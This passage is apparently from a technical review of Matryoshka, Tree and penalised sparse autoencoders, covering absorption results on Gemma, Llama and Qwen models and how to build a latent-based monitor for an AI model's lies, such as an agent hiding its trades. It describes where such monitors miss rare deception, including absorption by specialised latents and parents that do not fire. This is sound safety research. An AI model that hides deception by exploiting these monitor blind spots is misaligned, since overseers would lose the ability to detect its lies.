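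They then made the specific features unequally common, at 2, 20 and 50 percent, and no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight they found, 0.17, the general latent still included a little of the most common feature and absorption still affected the rarest. The trading calculation suggests this is because hedging increases with the share of deceptive tokens that occur in a given context, but the best degree of absorption does not. A broad deception latent might therefore be too sensitive to settings that often accompany lies in the training text, such as crime, and too weak in rare ones, such as an AI agent hiding its trades.

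On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten random starts for each setting. They got the best results on several tests when each prefix had about 0.75 times the weight of the next longer one, which gave the shortest a weight of 0.32. Compared with equal weights and with an ordinary SAE, this made it easier to detect concepts from few latents and reduced splitting, while absorption stayed low. But results on one test of removing unwanted concepts were better with higher weights on the short prefixes, and the researchers could not explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had tried smaller weights on short prefixes and rejected them because absorption and results on that same test got worse.

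### Results on standard tests

Bussmann and colleagues trained their main SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five prefixes. They compared these SAEs with six other designs, including BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents but have no nesting. At 40 active latents per token, a variant of the first-letter measure gave an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

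Nesting made reconstruction slightly worse, with the Matryoshka SAE explaining 70 percent of the variance in the activations and BatchTopK explaining 72 percent. Training with five prefixes also took about 50 percent longer. When the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, its predictions were about equally good with either SAE, as long as many latents were active.

On 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or a text's language, classifiers that used few latents did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs also did better in two tests of concept removal. In the first, the researchers trained a classifier on data where profession and gender always matched, switched off latents related to gender, and measured how much better the classifier then identified professions. In the second, they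 switched off latents for one class and checked whether only the classifier for that class got worse. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests with 100 active latents per token. The Matryoshka SAE scored 0.117 on the first, compared with 0.035 for BatchTopK, and 0.037 on the second, compared with 0.005.

Matryoshka SAEs also kept their advantage as dictionaries grew. From about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or stayed stable on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. A designer who needs a wide dictionary to capture rare concepts would therefore lose less performance with a nested one.

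However, nesting showed no clear benefit on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know exactly which concepts should be present. Matryoshka SAEs matched the other designs when few latents were active and did somewhat worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that these models are too small for so many active latents to be meaningful. That may explain the worse results, but not the lack of an advantage when few latents were active.

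### Other ways to preserve a broad latent

Jin and colleagues keep a single dictionary and add a penalty for pairs of similar latents. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2 + \|\mathbf{z}_j\|_2\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists the strengths of latent $i$ over a batch of tokens. The idea is that dividing one concept between two latents usually makes the sum of the two lengths greater.

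In a batch with six lies outside trading and four within it, the sum is 5.16 under the faithful code and 5.28 under the absorbing one. But it is only 4.88 if the second latent absorbs 45 percent of the deception direction, so the lengths alone would favour partial absorption. The similarity factor prevents this because the two directions in the faithful code are orthogonal and incur no penalty. Jin and colleagues' proof that the sum discourages absorption also depends on a condition that held for 88.1 percent of the absorbing pairs they examined.

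The penalty is weaker when the absorbing latent is hard to recognise. Under full absorption, $\rho^2$ is 0.5 if the trading and deception components are equally strong, but only 0.1 if the trading component is three times as strong. A latent like the one for "short" might incur almost no penalty, since its nearest neighbour could be a latent for some other word.

The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents. The last column measures how well reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect.

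| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Removing gender from a classifier | Affecting only one class | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.960 |
| BatchTopK with the similarity penalty | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.963 |

The penalty removed about two thirds of the absorption without harming reconstruction, but nesting removed more. On Llama-3-8B, the absorption rate was 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.041 with the penalty and 0.035 with nesting, although Jin and colleagues say their method, which uses the penalty, had the lowest rate at this model size. On Qwen3-8B, the rate was below 0.01 for every design. Absorption may be rare in that model, or the test may not work well at the layer they chose. Either way, a designer can't assume that one model's rate applies to another.

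*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specialised latent has a parent and can fire only when the parent does. If a latent for deceptive trades has the deception latent as its parent, it can't fully replace the deception latent in any case, because both must be active. It could still carry most of the signal, since the parent only has to be above zero. And because each latent has just one parent, the SAE might place it under "trading" instead, where it could fire without the deception latent. If a parent doesn't fire on a lie, its children can't either, so adding them to the monitor would not catch that lie.

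In tests on GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. Many of the Tree SAEs' latents never fired, even though training periodically moved inactive child latents to other parents.

Cao and colleagues also show that firing together is weak evidence that two latents are related. One parent latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. They therefore propose also training a linear probe to detect the child's activations and requiring both latents' decoder directions to be similar to the probe's. Applying this test to a family of deception latents chosen because they fire on the same answers would help remove latents for subjects that merely accompany lies.

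*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to keep useful latents from disappearing when researchers retrain an SAE. Each cycle trains a nested SAE, keeps the most influential latents from its shortest prefix, and freezes their encoder directions for the next round of training. A latent's influence on one token is its activation strength multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to its decoder direction. After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. SAEs built around these latents had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs, but their automatic labels became much less accurate when few latents were active.

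This selection would probably exclude a deception latent. The method scores each latent by a high percentile of its influence across the sampled tokens, such as the 99th. At that percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1 percent of tokens scores zero, however important it is when it fires. A designer could instead freeze the encoder direction of a chosen deception latent, although nobody appears to have tried this. The latent's threshold could still change in retraining, so the designer would have to measure its recall again.

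### What the tests imply for deception

None of these studies tested deception or hidden objectives. Their classification tasks covered professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, and Chanin and colleagues added parts of speech. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, so researchers could test deception latents in Gemma 3 models without training their own dictionary.

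The results show that a wide dictionary can avoid absorption, at least for first letters. They provide less evidence about rare concepts. A short prefix has room for only a few thousand latents, and the ones that reduce its error most are those that fire often and strongly. A latent for lies may therefore appear only in a later part of the list. There is then little benefit in latents after the next prefix boundary absorbing its cases, but latents in its own part can still absorb them.

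Jin and colleagues found no sign that absorption is worse for rare first letters, but even a rare first letter is probably far more common in ordinary text than lies are. They also appear to have made this comparison on an SAE without their penalty.

Nesting also can't create a general deception signal that the model lacks. If the fine-grained reading of splitting is right for deception, a broad latent in a short prefix would average the most common kinds of deception. It might look like a deception latent in tests on familiar lies but respond weakly to new ones. Nesting doesn't turn a latent for text about deception into one for the model's own lies, either.

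### Choosing a prefix for a monitor

The encoder computes every latent once, whichever prefix the decoder uses. A designer can therefore compare all the prefixes from one set of recorded activations by changing which latents to consider. With separate SAEs, the designer would first have to work out which latents correspond across them.

Firing rates suggest where to begin. Bussmann and colleagues report the average number of active latents in each prefix of an SAE with 36,864 latents. The increase from one prefix to the next gives a rough firing rate for the latents added.

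| Part of the dictionary | Active latents per token | Average latent fires on about |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,304 | 22 | 1 token in 105 |
| Next 2,304 | 3 | 1 token in 770 |
| Next 4,608 | 2 | 1 token in 2,300 |
| Next 9,216 | 2 | 1 token in 4,600 |
| Last 18,432 | 3 | 1 token in 6,100 |

Suppose one token in 2,000 belongs to a lie. A latent that fires at the first part's average rate would fire on about 19 times as many tokens as the lies contain, so at most about 5 percent of its activations could fall on lies. A latent that fires at the last part's average rate could cover at most a third of the tokens in lies. The second and third parts are more promising, though individual latents can differ greatly from these averages.

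The designer then needs both lies and honest text from each of several settings, such as exams, sales and trading. For each prefix, they would select the best latent using all but one setting, set its threshold for an acceptable false-positive rate, and measure its recall on the setting they left out. They would repeat this, leaving out each setting in turn. Leaving one out is essential because a longer prefix contains every latent in the shorter ones. The best result on the data used for selection therefore cannot get worse as the prefix grows, even if the chosen latent is becoming too specialised.

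The designer should compare prefixes by recall in the worst setting, since an average can hide a setting where recall is zero. They should also compare false alarms in each setting. If honest text about trading causes far more false alarms than other honest text, the latent probably includes some of the trading direction. A longer prefix may then contain a latent with less of that direction, or a detector that combines latents could subtract the trading latent's activation.

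If recall falls sharply in one setting as the prefix grows, a specialised latent has probably replaced the broad one in the selection, and the designer can keep the earlier latent. If no prefix has a latent that works in every setting, other latents in the same part of the dictionary may have absorbed some of the broad latent's cases. Retraining with another boundary might help, but when Bussmann and colleagues increased the number of prefixes from five to ten, absorption fell slightly, while reconstruction and the accuracy of the latents' labels became much worse. They also tried choosing the boundaries at random during training, which would avoid leaving the same latents unprotected throughout. The results were similar to those with fixed boundaries, or slightly worse.
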